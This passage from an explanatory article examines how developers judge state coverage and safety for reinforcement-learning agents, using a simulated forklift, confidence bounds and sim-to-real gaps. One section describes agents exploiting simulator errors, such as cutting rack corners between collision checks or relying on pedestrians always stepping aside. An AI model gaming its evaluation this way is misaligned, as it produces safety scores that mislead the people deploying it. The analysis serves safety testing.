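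A *projection* compresses many variables into two axes. *Principal component analysis*, the method in Kalra and colleagues' tool, finds the two directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. The forklift's load varies by up to 2,000 kilograms and its distance to an obstacle by up to 10 metres, while its speed varies by 4 metres per second and the friction coefficient by only 0.4. Without rescaling, the two axes would show almost nothing but load and distance. A forklift moving slowly on a dry floor and one moving fast on a wet floor would appear at almost the same point if their load and distance were the same.

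Rescaling the variables helps, but if all four vary independently, two axes can keep only half of the variation. Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that their method has drawbacks and suggest alternatives such as *t-SNE*, which is designed to keep close neighbours together but doesn't preserve longer distances.

Hernandez and colleagues used t-SNE to plot each of 10,000 training games as a point on a map. They added contour lines to show where the points were densest and arrows to follow the agent through 20 stages of training. Under one training scheme, the agent first played like an opponent that always chooses rock, then like one that always chooses paper. A developer could use such a map to check whether an agent keeps returning to old behaviour.

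The researchers caution that separately calculated maps may not be comparable, so they mapped the games from all their training schemes together. The regions also mean little until someone labels them, and the method works best in simple, predictable environments. The map can't show whether the agent visited every possible state, because an empty area may not represent missed states and a solid cloud of points may still leave some out.

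### Replays and notable moments

A replay shows how a failure developed, which a map of visits can't. The developer can see that the forklift turned too late, skidded and hit the rack. But one replay doesn't show how often this happens, and nobody can watch all the runs from a thousand simulators.

Some tools therefore pick out moments worth watching. Kalra and colleagues describe one framework that does this based on how often the agent met each state, how certain it was of its actions, and how it moved from low-value situations to high-value ones. *Neetyabhas* extends related measures by Sequeira and Gervasio to compare algorithms for epidemic policy. A tool like this could find the forklift's three fast runs on a wet floor because such runs are rare, but it could easily overlook a mistake that the forklift makes often and with high certainty.

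Finding a notable moment also doesn't show what the agent learned from it. *Vizarel* (2020), a paper on a visualisation system for reinforcement learning, says that existing interfaces leave questions open, including how "experiencing noteworthy states" affects the resulting policy. Replays can also mislead because developers often look at a different version of the state from the one the agent receives, as Deshpande, Eysenbach and Schneider (2020) point out in *Interactive Visualization for Debugging RL*. A puddle may be obvious in an overhead replay but invisible to the forklift's two cameras.

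### Inspecting an agent in virtual reality

In *Towers of Saliency*, Douglas, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) built a three-dimensional display that a developer can walk around while wearing a headset. It shows which tiles influence an agent that plays Pommerman, a game in which players place bombs on a grid. At each step, the software changed one tile at a time to a value the agent had never seen and measured how much the agent's choice of action changed. It displayed the results as a layer of blocks, with larger blocks for more influential tiles. The layers for a whole game form a tower about two metres tall.

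A developer can follow how the agent's sensitivity to different parts of the board changes during a game. The display shows how much changing a tile affected the likelihood of an action, but not whether it made the action more or less likely. It also covers one game at a time, so it doesn't show which situations the agent never met in training. Douglas and colleagues present the design without a user study.

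People can also use virtual reality to test an agent directly. In the interview *Training AI & Robots in VR with NVIDIA's Project Holodeck* (Bye, 2017), Omer Shapira, a designer at NVIDIA, described a simulated robot that played dominoes with visitors wearing headsets. He said many people tried to break it and discovered strange behaviour. This is a useful way to find failures the developers didn't think of, but the interview gives only an anecdote and doesn't compare VR with testing on an ordinary screen.

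### Augmented reality on a physical scene

Augmented reality can show what a robot intends to do before it moves. In *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021), a headset shows the paths a robot arm has learned from demonstrations, drawn over the arm itself, so a person can notice if a path goes through a table. But the overlay shows only what the robot plans to do from its current position, so a person can't use it to check a state that nobody has set up in the room.

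Diehl, Plopski and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Reality interface to verify Robot Learning*, came closest to testing whether such displays help people inspect a robot's learning. Eighteen participants used three designs to look for errors in behaviour that people had taught a robot. They report that augmented reality gives more realistic feedback than a traditional simulation, without requiring a model of the whole environment.

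*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes an interface that combines a headset with a vibrating wristband. Coloured spheres mark the points a robot has learned to reach, and the system also detects when the robot is uncertain. Participants rated whether they could tell what the robot was learning and what it was still uncertain about. These ratings measure how well people think they understand the robot, so they can be high even when people miss a gap in its learning.

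Other user studies examined how demonstrations are collected. In *ARMADA* (2024), 15 participants demonstrated tasks by hand, with and without a virtual robot copying their movements. In *ARCap* (2024), 20 participants used a system with augmented-reality feedback and an older one without it, and the study then tested whether robots could replay their movements.

The best evidence that an overlay adds something comes from Xu and colleagues. Their demonstrators wear headsets and hold a pair of grippers, so they can collect data without a robot. Meanwhile, the policy makes ten predictions of what it would do from the same position. The software compares these with the person's movement:

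E = average distance from the person's movement to the predictions − ½ × average distance between predictions.

If E exceeds a threshold, the software marks the place in the headset as one where the policy may be weak. If the person moves left around an obstacle and all ten predictions go right, 20 centimetres away, E is 20 centimetres. If five predictions go left and five go right, E is only 4.4 centimetres, because some of them follow the person's route. E measures disagreement, so the software can also mark a place where the policy's different route would have worked.

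The large drops in the robot's success rate happened when demonstrators could see neither the predicted paths nor the marked places. When an overlay showed them both, the same amount of new data raised success at folding clothes from 80% to 90% and at stacking cubes from 40% to 55%. The comparison covers one round of training on each of two tasks, and it doesn't separate the effect of the paths from that of the markers.

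A phone can provide a similar display. In *RoboPocket*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attached a phone to a handheld gripper and drew the policy's predicted path on its screen as a row of virtual coins. In one test, users either followed the path until it went wrong or explored freely and asked for new predictions as they went. Free exploration cut the time for each useful correction from 76 to 39 seconds, and final performance was about the same.

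Fang and colleagues also compared their method with an expert who watched videos of the robot's failures and recorded corrections. On towel folding, the expert's corrections lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.50, while the phone method reached 0.88. Across all four tasks, however, the two performed similarly. The phone users also saw predictions from a policy that kept updating, so the overlay may not explain the whole difference on towel folding.

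Both systems learn from demonstrations, and both studies measured how well the robot performed afterwards. Neither study had people look for gaps in the experience of an agent that learned by trial and error. *Ghost Policies* (Olaz, 2025) comes closer to that task with a proposal for a headset that would show an agent's past failures as transparent "ghosts" moving beside the live agent. Olaz argues that no existing framework uses augmented reality to study reinforcement learning agents in this way, but has not yet tested the proposal.

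There is little direct evidence that a headset helps developers judge coverage. A 2019 claim held that extended reality would let them understand which states an agent had "visited and trained upon", but this depends mainly on logging, and developers can read a log on an ordinary screen.

### Agents that test virtual worlds

In the EU-funded iv4XR project, software agents explore virtual worlds to find faults in them. *An Agent-based Architecture for AI-Enhanced Automated Testing for XR Systems* (Prasetya, Shirzadehhajimahmood and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. A tester gives the agent a task, such as checking that it can reach a particular room. The agent then finds its way there using programmed rules and route planning, which developers could later combine with machine learning.

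Many earlier testing tools used reinforcement learning to discover as many new states as possible. Prasetya and colleagues expect that exploring an interactive world without a specific goal is unlikely to test it effectively. Their tasks can require the agent to reach a state and check that something is true there. In a shopping application, for example, the agent might have to find the purchase page and confirm that the cancel button empties the basket. Reaching the page would count towards coverage even if the button were broken.

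Each agent keeps a structured list of the objects it has seen and their properties. The list can become outdated, for instance if a door closes after the agent leaves the room, so the software records the time of each observation. A developer who uses the list to judge coverage would have to compare it with the world's actual state.

GoodAI, a company in the project, chose the game Space Engineers for a pilot. Human testers had been recording their key presses, mouse movements and screenshots in one- or two-minute sessions. After a change to the game's code, a tool replayed the inputs and compared the new screenshots with the old ones. This could reveal that an existing feature had broken, but people still had to record tests for every new feature. GoodAI wanted agents to take over some of that work. In 2021 the project was testing its agents on three-dimensional games and had left virtual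 reality for later.

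## What a coverage figure says about risk

Even if a simulated forklift failed exactly when a physical one would, a developer would still have to infer the risk of future failures from the log. In the imaginary training run described earlier, the final policy passed all 100 test runs at low speed with a light load on a dry floor. Its true failure rate in that cell could still be almost 3%.

### What a clean record proves

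If a truck fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. After n runs without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. A hundred clean runs support a limit of 3%, and 3,000 support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with some procedure, provided they have treated more than 30 patients.

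The 95% confidence level means that a truck with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the truck had that failure rate in each of its 2,000 cells, about 100 cells would show no failures after 3,000 runs each. A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The length of a run matters too. If each run lasts 20 seconds, an eight-hour shift contains 1,440 of them. A truck that fails once in 1,000 runs would get through only 24% of its shifts without a failure.

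The reliability of a clean record also depends on the check that produced it. When a study reports that a treatment had no adverse effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. If the forklift simulator checks only for collisions, a run in which the truck throws off its load will count as clean.

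The upper limit is a cautious figure, and treating it as the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a new policy has had no failures in 3,000 runs, and an older one has failed 150 times in 300,000, or once in 2,000. The new policy has the higher upper limit because it has had less testing, so a manager who compares upper limits will keep the older one, even though the new one may be far safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious limits can backfire in this way when people use them in further calculations. It recommends starting from a *prior*, a statement of what the developer already knows about likely failure rates, and updating it with the test results.

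The choice of prior affects the estimated failure rate when there are no failures to count. After 3,000 runs without a failure, two standard priors for a developer who claims to know nothing give average estimates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000. The paper therefore favors a prior based on information such as the record of similar trucks.

### How far a car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same arithmetic for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, treating each mile as a run. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate for self-driving cars is no higher would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

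That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The table adds two harder goals and two more common kinds of failure. The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it exists.

| Goal | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries | Miles needed for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
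| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The hundred cars would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better than human drivers, they would have to drive 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock considered even these figures optimistic, because the calculation treats the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

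By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving serious injury or death. Differences that large are clear at this mileage, but the company says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

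Waymo's total is close to 275 million miles, but the 275 million figure applies only to a single unchanging system with no deaths. Waymo's miles come from many software releases, and under a strict reading of the rule of three, the count restarts with each release. The company replies that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that safety researchers commonly pool data from different versions of a technology. It uses a separate process to decide whether a new release is safe enough.

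A perfect simulator would largely remove this obstacle. Ten thousand simulated cars running in real time at 25 miles per hour would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks, and the developer could repeat this for every release. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and other methods, though they expected some uncertainty to remain.

### How often the next run will be new

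None of this arithmetic uses state coverage. Three thousand clean runs give the same limit whether they visited 97% of the forklift's cells or 4%. Cell coverage also doesn't measure how often the forklift will meet conditions that testing never included, since the 60 cells it missed might come up every hour or never.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this during their wartime codebreaking. By the *Good–Turing estimate*,

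chance that the next run lands in an unseen cell ≈ f₁/n,

where f₁ is again the number of cells seen exactly once and n is the number of runs. If 10,000 independent runs include 50 cells seen exactly once, about 0.5% of further runs will land in an unseen cell.

To see why, set aside one run at a time and check whether its cell appears among the other 9,999. For 50 of the runs it doesn't. Any of those 50 would have been a surprise if it had come last, so about 50 runs in 10,000 are surprises. (This assumes that each run supplies one cell, for example its starting conditions. If a run passes through many cells, f₁ should be the number of cells that appear in only one run, and f₁/n then estimates how many new cells a further run will add on average.)

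The result can differ greatly from cell coverage. An agent that has visited only 40% of all cells may still spend 99.5% of its time in those cells, because most of the rest almost never occur. The Chao1 estimator uses the same kind of count to estimate how many states are unvisited, whereas Good–Turing estimates how often the truck will encounter them.

The developer can combine this with the rule of three. If all 10,000 runs were clean, the overall failure rate is at most about 0.03%, including failures in unseen cells. But since only 0.5% of runs land in unseen cells, the truck could fail in 6% of those runs without the overall rate exceeding 0.03%.

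### What counts as an independent run

An hour of forklift driving produces 54,000 rows in the log, but each row is much like the one before. Between one row and the next, the truck moves at most 27 centimetres, its load doesn't change, and the floor is usually just as dry. If the correlation between successive rows is 0.99 and fades steadily as rows get further apart, the 54,000 rows contain about as much information about an average as 271 independent ones.

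The Good–Turing estimate can be even less accurate. Suppose a truck enters a new cell every second and stays there for the whole second. After 200 seconds, its log has 3,000 rows covering 200 cells, with 15 rows for each cell. No cell appears exactly once, so the estimated chance of entering an unseen cell is zero, even though the truck has entered one every second.

The developer should therefore count whole runs, each with freshly chosen conditions. Whole runs can still depend on each other. A thousand parallel copies that share one warehouse layout sample the driving a thousand times but the layout only once. A search tool such as CureFuzz makes new starting situations by altering old ones, so its runs aren't independent either.

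Both formulas also require test runs with the same mix of conditions as deployment. Suppose a developer runs 100 tests in each of the forklift's 2,000 cells and sees no failures. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.5 failures in 100,000 runs, but only for a forklift that encounters every cell equally often. A working forklift might spend half its runs in just five cells, 10% in each. Those five cells had only 500 of the 200,000 tests, so the forklift could be failing there in 0.6% of runs, or 0.3% of all its runs, which is 200 times the first limit.

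The Good–Turing estimate has the same weakness. If floors are wet in half the tests but the warehouse is nearly always dry, f₁/n estimates how often new cells will turn up in further testing, but not how often they will turn up in the warehouse. Importance sampling can correct for this if the developer knows the true mix of conditions in the warehouse.

### The coverage ratio

The factor of 200 is an example of what reinforcement learning theorists call *concentrability*, or the coverage ratio. They usually apply it to training data:

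C = the largest value of d(s)/μ(s) over all states s.

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and μ(s) is that state's share of the training data. A state with 10% of deployment time and 0.1% of the data has a ratio of 100. In the forklift tests, each of the five busy cells had 10% of the runs in use and 0.05% of those in testing, a ratio of 200. If the data match deployment exactly, C is 1.

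The ratio limits how much worse an average can get when the policy is put to use. Suppose the agent's predictions of its stopping distance are off by one millimetre on average over the training data. In the worst case, all of that error comes from the state that makes up 0.1% of the data, where the predictions are off by a metre. The policy spends 10% of its time there, so its average error in use is ten centimetres, or 100 times the average in training. The average error in use can't be more than C times the average in training, because no state's share of the policy's time is more than C times its share of the data.

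Theorems about learning from a fixed set of data build on this. A typical one promises that the learned policy's average reward will fall short of the best policy's by no more than about

k·√(C/n),

where n is the number of independent samples and k grows with the length of a run and the variety of functions the agent can learn. Raising C from 1 to 100 makes the possible shortfall ten times as large, and the developer would need 100 times as much data to bring it back down.

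The assumptions are demanding. If the policy spends any time in a state that is missing from the data, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. In the full version, the ratio applies to pairs of states and actions. Many of the theorems also require a limit on C for every policy the algorithm might consider, because an algorithm can overestimate the value of an action it has no data on. More cautious algorithms lower their estimates for such actions, and they need the data to cover only one good policy.

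The neural network must also be able to represent the values it is learning, and usually the intermediate values that arise during training. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that even with a small C and a network able to represent the correct values, an algorithm in the worst case needs more data as the number of states grows.

Finally, the guarantee applies to average reward. If a collision subtracts 10 points and happens once in 10,000 runs, it lowers the average by 0.001 points. A policy can therefore come as close to the best average reward as any theorem guarantees and still hit someone every few weeks.

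### Ten variables, ten billion cells

The forklift's four variables gave 2,000 cells. Ten variables with ten ranges each would give ten billion. If a truck entered a new cell with every row of its log, it would need 21 years to visit each cell once. Supporting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in every cell would take a thousand simulators 19,000 years of 20-second tests.

The coverage ratio also gets worse. A developer who doesn't know where the policy will go might spread the data evenly, so that each cell has one ten-billionth of it. If the policy then spends 10% of its time in one cell, C is a billion.

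The rule of three is unaffected because it doesn't count cells, which is its main advantage over coverage when the state space is large. The Good–Turing estimate is less robust. With cells this small, 10,000 runs could easily land in 10,000 different cells, and f₁/n would be 100% even though most of the runs would be new only in details that don't matter.

Developers don't expect to test every cell in such a space, so they rely on the policy to apply what it learned in one cell to similar cells. The evidence is mixed on whether agents with higher coverage do this better.

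### Does higher coverage mean better behaviour?

*Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, the study of epidemic control, assumes the connection: "The higher the coverage during training, the better the algorithm's performance." It ranks eight algorithms that set lockdowns and vaccination drives for a simulated town of 1,000 people. Two of the five ranking measures are kinds of coverage. Another is how often a test sequence ends in the best cell, where less than 5% of the population is mildly ill, less than 5% is in hospital and less than 5% of households are in severe financial trouble.

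The results of one experiment, in which good masks were plentiful, run the other way:

| Algorithm | Reachable cells visited in training | Test sequences ending in the best cell |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 11.1% | 100% |
| TD3, uncertain states and actions | 11.1% | 100% |
| DDPG, uncertain states | 15.6% | 79% |
| TD3, uncertain actions | 15.6% | 0% |
| DDPG, uncertain actions | 24.4% | 0% |
| TD3 | 28.9% | 35% |
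| TD3, uncertain states | 28.9% | 0% |
| DDPG, uncertain states and actions | 31.1% | 0% |

The correlation between the two columns is about −0.76, probably because an algorithm that controls the epidemic well usually keeps the town out of the worse cells, which lowers its coverage. Likewise, a forklift that never skids would have lower coverage than one that skids often.

The study nevertheless ranks plain TD3 first in this experiment. The two algorithms with perfect scores beat it on all three measures that don't involve coverage. In a second experiment, with few good masks, the correlation is weaker, at about −0.28, and the algorithm with the highest coverage is also one of the better performers. Sixteen results from one small simulation can't establish that coverage does harm, but they don't support the assumption behind the ranking.

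A better test would change how an agent explores and then measure how well it handles new situations. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, starting with a case where wider training clearly helps. An agent has to reach the centre of a cross from one of its four arms. Each of the four training versions has its own starting arm and background colour. An agent that practises only the best route in each version can learn to choose its move by colour, because on those routes the colour always predicts the right move. Such an agent solves all four versions but fails on a white background. When the agent also practises from the other arms in every version, the colour no longer predicts the move, and the agent is more likely to learn to use its position.

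In a larger task, the agent had to find a goal in a grid of four connected rooms. The researchers trained it on 200 layouts and tested it on 200 others that it could not have encountered in training. Adding some random moves to its training data improved its test results slightly, but made its estimates of future reward less accurate on average across all the states in the training layouts. The agent had seen the results of an unusual move without learning what would happen if it then behaved sensibly.

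Weltevrede and colleagues therefore proposed *Explore-Go*. At the start of each run, the agent explores for a random number of steps. It then attempts the task as usual from wherever it ends up, and the main policy trains only on that attempt. The method improved test results with several learning algorithms, even though the exploratory steps used part of the same training budget.

A rival method that keeps exploring throughout training visited a larger share of state–action pairs than Explore-Go, but its reward estimates were less accurate and it did worse on the new layouts. Increasing the standard algorithm's novelty bonus also made the agent explore more, but its estimates didn't become more accurate and it generalised less well than with Explore-Go. The researchers say that their results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Most of their tasks involve reaching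 a place, and the scores measure success at the task, not safety. Still, the experiments suggest that visiting more states helps an agent generalise mainly when it also learns to estimate rewards accurately in those states.

### Coverage and the number of faults found

Software testers have debated a similar question for much longer. They measure *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests runs. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, planted small faults in the programs, and counted how many each set caught.

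Larger sets of tests cover more code and also catch more faults, which can make coverage look like a better guide to fault detection than it is. When the researchers compared sets with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was low to moderate. Stricter kinds of code coverage were no more informative.

For neural networks, the counterpart is *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. According to Guo and colleagues, tools that generate tests to raise such measures rest on the assumption that wider coverage makes finding errors more likely. Their survey lists the link between coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge in the field.

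Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They altered a test generator to increase neuron coverage. Its tests then found fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the network towards a narrower set of answers. Once coverage became the target, the generator could raise it with odd inputs that had little to do with the network's real weaknesses.

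The results described earlier are mixed for state coverage and similar measures. CureFuzz did well on both coverage and crashes, but it searches for failures as well as novelty. In the comparison of the two older tools, and in Franco-Vivo's traffic simulation, higher coverage often went with fewer crashes or fewer useful tests. A developer who compares two logs only by coverage percentage could easily choose the one that contains less information about danger.

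### What was not tested

Coverage is a much more reliable guide to what is missing. Inozemtseva and Holmes reached the same view about code coverage. They advised against using it as a target but thought it useful for finding the parts of a program that tests have neglected. Running a faulty line doesn't always expose the fault, but no test can expose it without running that line.

The same holds for the forklift. A marked cell shows only that the truck was in those conditions at least once. If a cell is empty, nobody has tested the truck in those conditions, and the developer won't know whether it can cope with them until somebody does.

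The developer can also use empty cells to decide what to test next. Running 3,000 tests in each of the 60 fast, heavily loaded, wet-floor cells that the forklift missed would take 180,000 runs, which a thousand simulators could finish in an hour. If the truck completed them all without crashing, the developer could put its failure rate in each cell at no more than about 1 in 1,000. If it crashed, the developer would have found the problem before anyone loaded a physical truck. Gaps in variables missing from the log, such as fork height, don't show up as empty cells.

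## Whether lessons from the virtual environment hold in the physical one

A forklift agent can pass 3,000 simulated tests in every cell and still hit a physical rack. Suppose it has learned to brake from 3.4 metres per second when a rack is three metres ahead. With the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.2, the truck just stops in time. If the physical floor has a coefficient of 0.15, the truck needs 3.9 metres to stop and hits the rack at about 1.7 metres per second. The log correctly records that the agent visited this state and handled it well, but it covers only the simulated floor.

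Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that the reality gap, often treated as one thing, consists of many smaller gaps. They also distinguish it from the *performance gap*, the difference between a policy's average score in simulation and on the physical machine. The performance gap can be small even when the simulator is poor, if the policy doesn't depend on what the simulator gets wrong. For instance, a forklift that never exceeds walking pace stops within 70 centimetres on either floor.

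### Where the differences come from

The table applies some of the sources in the survey to the forklift.

| Source of the gap | Common simplification in simulators | Possible result in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics | Objects are rigid and contact follows a simple friction rule | A pallet bends and slides off the forks |
| Unrealistic sensors | Cameras have no lens flare, and noise is the same everywhere | Low sun through the loading door hides a pallet |
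| Missing variables | Brakes, tyres and batteries never heat up or wear out | The truck takes longer to stop late in the shift |
| Unrealistic people | Pedestrians follow preset paths | A worker turns back to pick up a dropped glove |
| Delays | Commands take effect at once | The truck travels further before the brakes engage |

At 4 metres per second, a delay of a tenth of a second between the command and the braking adds 40 centimetres to the stopping distance. Perception can be much easier in simulation. In *Fail2Progress* (2025), a robotics project, the simulator supplied the exact outline of every object, whereas the physical robot had to work with partial views of cluttered scenes.

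Some of the differences come from equipment that protects the physical machine. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes the transfer of simulated movements to AIREC, a robot for moving objects and people. The physical robot stopped itself whenever the commanded forces or the errors in its joint positions exceeded its rated limits. Its motors also ran under a controller whose exact equation the researchers didn't know, and the mismatch with the simulator grew as the joints moved faster. The team replayed the simulated movements at a third of the training rate. This worked, but the simulator's log therefore contains many fast movements that the physical robot never made.

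### How an agent exploits a simulator's mistakes

Training in a simulator favours whatever behaviour scores well there, even if the high score comes from an error in the simulator. Suppose 100 driving styles are equally good on a physical truck, and the simulator's score for each is off by a random amount, typically about one point. The style that scores highest in simulation will look about 2.5 points better than it is. With a million styles, the winner will look almost 5 points better. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore still greatly overestimate how well the policy the developer plans to use will perform.

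Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies". For example, simulators usually check for collisions only at separate instants, so a fast forklift could clip the corner of a rack between two checks without the simulator detecting it. If cutting the corner this way saved time, an agent would learn to do it.

Similarly, if pedestrians in the simulator always step aside, the agent has no reason to slow down for them. It might then deliver every pallet on time in its first week at a real warehouse only because nobody stood in its way. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that a policy which succeeds at its task after transfer "may still transfer an invalid safety assumption".

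A novelty bonus can make the problem worse by rewarding the agent for finding new states that exist only because of a programming error. These states also raise its state coverage, even though no physical truck could enter them.

### Why dangerous states are often modelled worst

Developers have the least physical data on the states they most want to explore. Drivers avoid those states, and few companies will crash a forklift on purpose to collect data. If a forklift makes 1,440 runs in a shift and meets a dangerous combination once in 100,000 runs, it will take about 70 shifts to produce a single example.

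Data from ordinary driving may contain no information about the floor's friction limit, which matters in an emergency stop. Gentle braking, at 1 metre per second squared, requires a friction coefficient of only about 0.1. Recordings of it would look the same on a floor with a coefficient of 0.15 as on one with 0.6, so a developer could make a simulator match thousands of them perfectly and still get the wrong emergency stopping distance.

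Physics is harder to simulate near a machine's limits, where tyres slide, loads shift and batteries can't supply the power the controller expects. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of a simulator with slightly different physical parameters. For a four-legged robot, spikes in disagreement between the versions coincided with the robot stumbling or flipping over.

### How small errors add up

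A standard result limits how much a simulator's errors can change the probability of failure over a whole run. The error at each step is the *total variation*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and the physical environment give to the same event. If the probability of a skid on the next step is 2% in the simulator and 2.1% on the physical floor, and no other event's probability differs by more, the total variation is 0.001. The result assumes that the total variation is at most ε for every state and action.

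Now imagine a simulated truck and a physical one that start in the same state and follow the same policy. It is always possible to pair up their random outcomes so that their next states match with probability at least 1 − ε. (This is one of the textbook facts about total variation that *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) sets out.) As long as the states match, the policy behaves identically in both. The trucks therefore part ways at any given step with probability at most ε, and at some point during T steps with probability at most Tε. If they never part, either both fail or neither does. Hence

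|physical chance of failure − simulated chance of failure| ≤ Tε.

If ε is 0.001, the two probabilities can differ by up to 0.1 over 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual calculation overstates how errors accumulate. Two trucks can part only if they are still together, and the probability that they are still together after T steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵀ. The probability that they have parted by then is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ, which never reaches 1.

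| Steps | Time at 15 decisions a second | Simple limit, Tε | Tighter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 seconds | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 20 seconds | 30% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 67 seconds | 100% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 11 minutes | no limit | 99.995% |

Nobody can improve on the tighter limit without further assumptions. Lobel and Parr prove this for predictions of reward with a two-state example, and an example with burst tyres shows the same for failure. If tyres never burst in the simulator but burst with probability 0.001 at each step on the physical truck, 63% of physical trucks will have had a burst tyre after 1,000 steps, compared with none of the simulated trucks.

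An agent with a clean record in simulation could still fail often in the physical environment. After 3,000 simulated runs of 20 seconds without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the simulated failure rate. With ε at 0.001, the physical rate could still be about 26%. The simulator's ε would have to be about three in a million to add no more than another 0.1 percentage points of uncertainty.

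By this measure, many simulators are far worse than 0.001. If a simulator predicts a speed of exactly 3 metres per second and the truck always travels at 3.01, the total variation is 1, the highest possible value, although the error is trivial. The *Wasserstein distance*, which As and colleagues use instead, measures how far apart the predictions are. Using it requires assuming that similar states lead to similar future costs, which is reasonable in an open aisle but less so beside a rack, where a centimetre can determine whether the truck collides.

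The limit also describes the worst case, in which errors never fade. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, study a drone whose training model assumes that it tilts instantly on command. The physical drone takes a moment to catch up. They prove that it stays safe with probability at least

1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

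In this formula, δ is the failure probability the designer allows in the simplified model, e₀ is the initial error in the tilt, and D limits the total change in the policy's tilt commands over the flight. α is the share of the error left after each step, β describes how much each new command adds to that error, and L converts errors in tilt into differences in probability. The number of steps doesn't appear, so a drone that flies smoothly can stay close to its simulated behaviour for a long time. If the policy keeps changing its tilt commands, D grows and the drone loses this benefit.

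### Fitting the simulator and randomising it

The most direct remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. In *system identification*, the developer records how the physical machine responds to commands, runs the same commands in simulation, and adjusts the simulator's friction, masses and delays until the responses match. If the equations themselves are wrong, a neural network can learn the remaining difference and correct the simulator's predictions. Aljalbout and colleagues describe such corrections for the airflow around fast drones and for soft robotic arms.

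How well a simulator matches the physical environment depends on the recordings used to correct it. A network that learned its corrections from dry floors could easily make the simulator less accurate on wet ones. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) proposes an upper limit on the simulator's error that can vary with the state and control input and that holds with a stated probability. A developer could compare these limits with the map of visited states and give less weight to visits where the simulator is unreliable.

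*Domain randomisation* trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, because the simulator does not match reality exactly. *A Minimalist Retargeting-Guided Reinforcement Learning Recipe for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes this method for a robot that handles objects. Each parallel simulation draws its own parameters. The agent receives positions that are off by up to 2 millimetres and angles that are off by up to about one degree, and its observations arrive up to two control steps late. Later in training, the software also pushes the robot and the object every one to five seconds. Gravity starts at zero and rises to its normal strength over the first 130,000 steps, so the agent can learn the movements before it has to cope with weight.

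If the forklift had trained with friction coefficients randomised between 0.1 and 0.6, it would have practised on floors with a coefficient of about 0.15. It couldn't have memorised three metres as a safe stopping distance, so it would have had to brake early or learn to judge the floor's grip. But randomisation covers only the variables that someone thought to vary, so varying the friction wouldn't teach the forklift how hot brakes behave.

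Averages can also hide a dangerous version of the environment. Suppose the developer allows one collision in 100 runs. The truck never crashes in 90% of the simulated warehouses but crashes in 8% of runs in the rest. Its average crash rate is 0.8%, so it passes. If the physical warehouse resembles the bad ones, the truck will crash about eight times as often as the developer allowed. This averaging is one reason that As and colleagues give for why domain randomisation can underestimate danger.

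The developer can catch this by logging the randomised parameters of each run and checking the failure rate for each version separately.

### Penalising uncertainty

SPiDR, the method that As and colleagues propose, discourages the agent from relying on states where the simulator may be wrong. At every step, the software predicts the next state with several randomised versions of the simulator and measures how much the predictions vary. It then replaces the ordinary safety cost c with

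c + λv,

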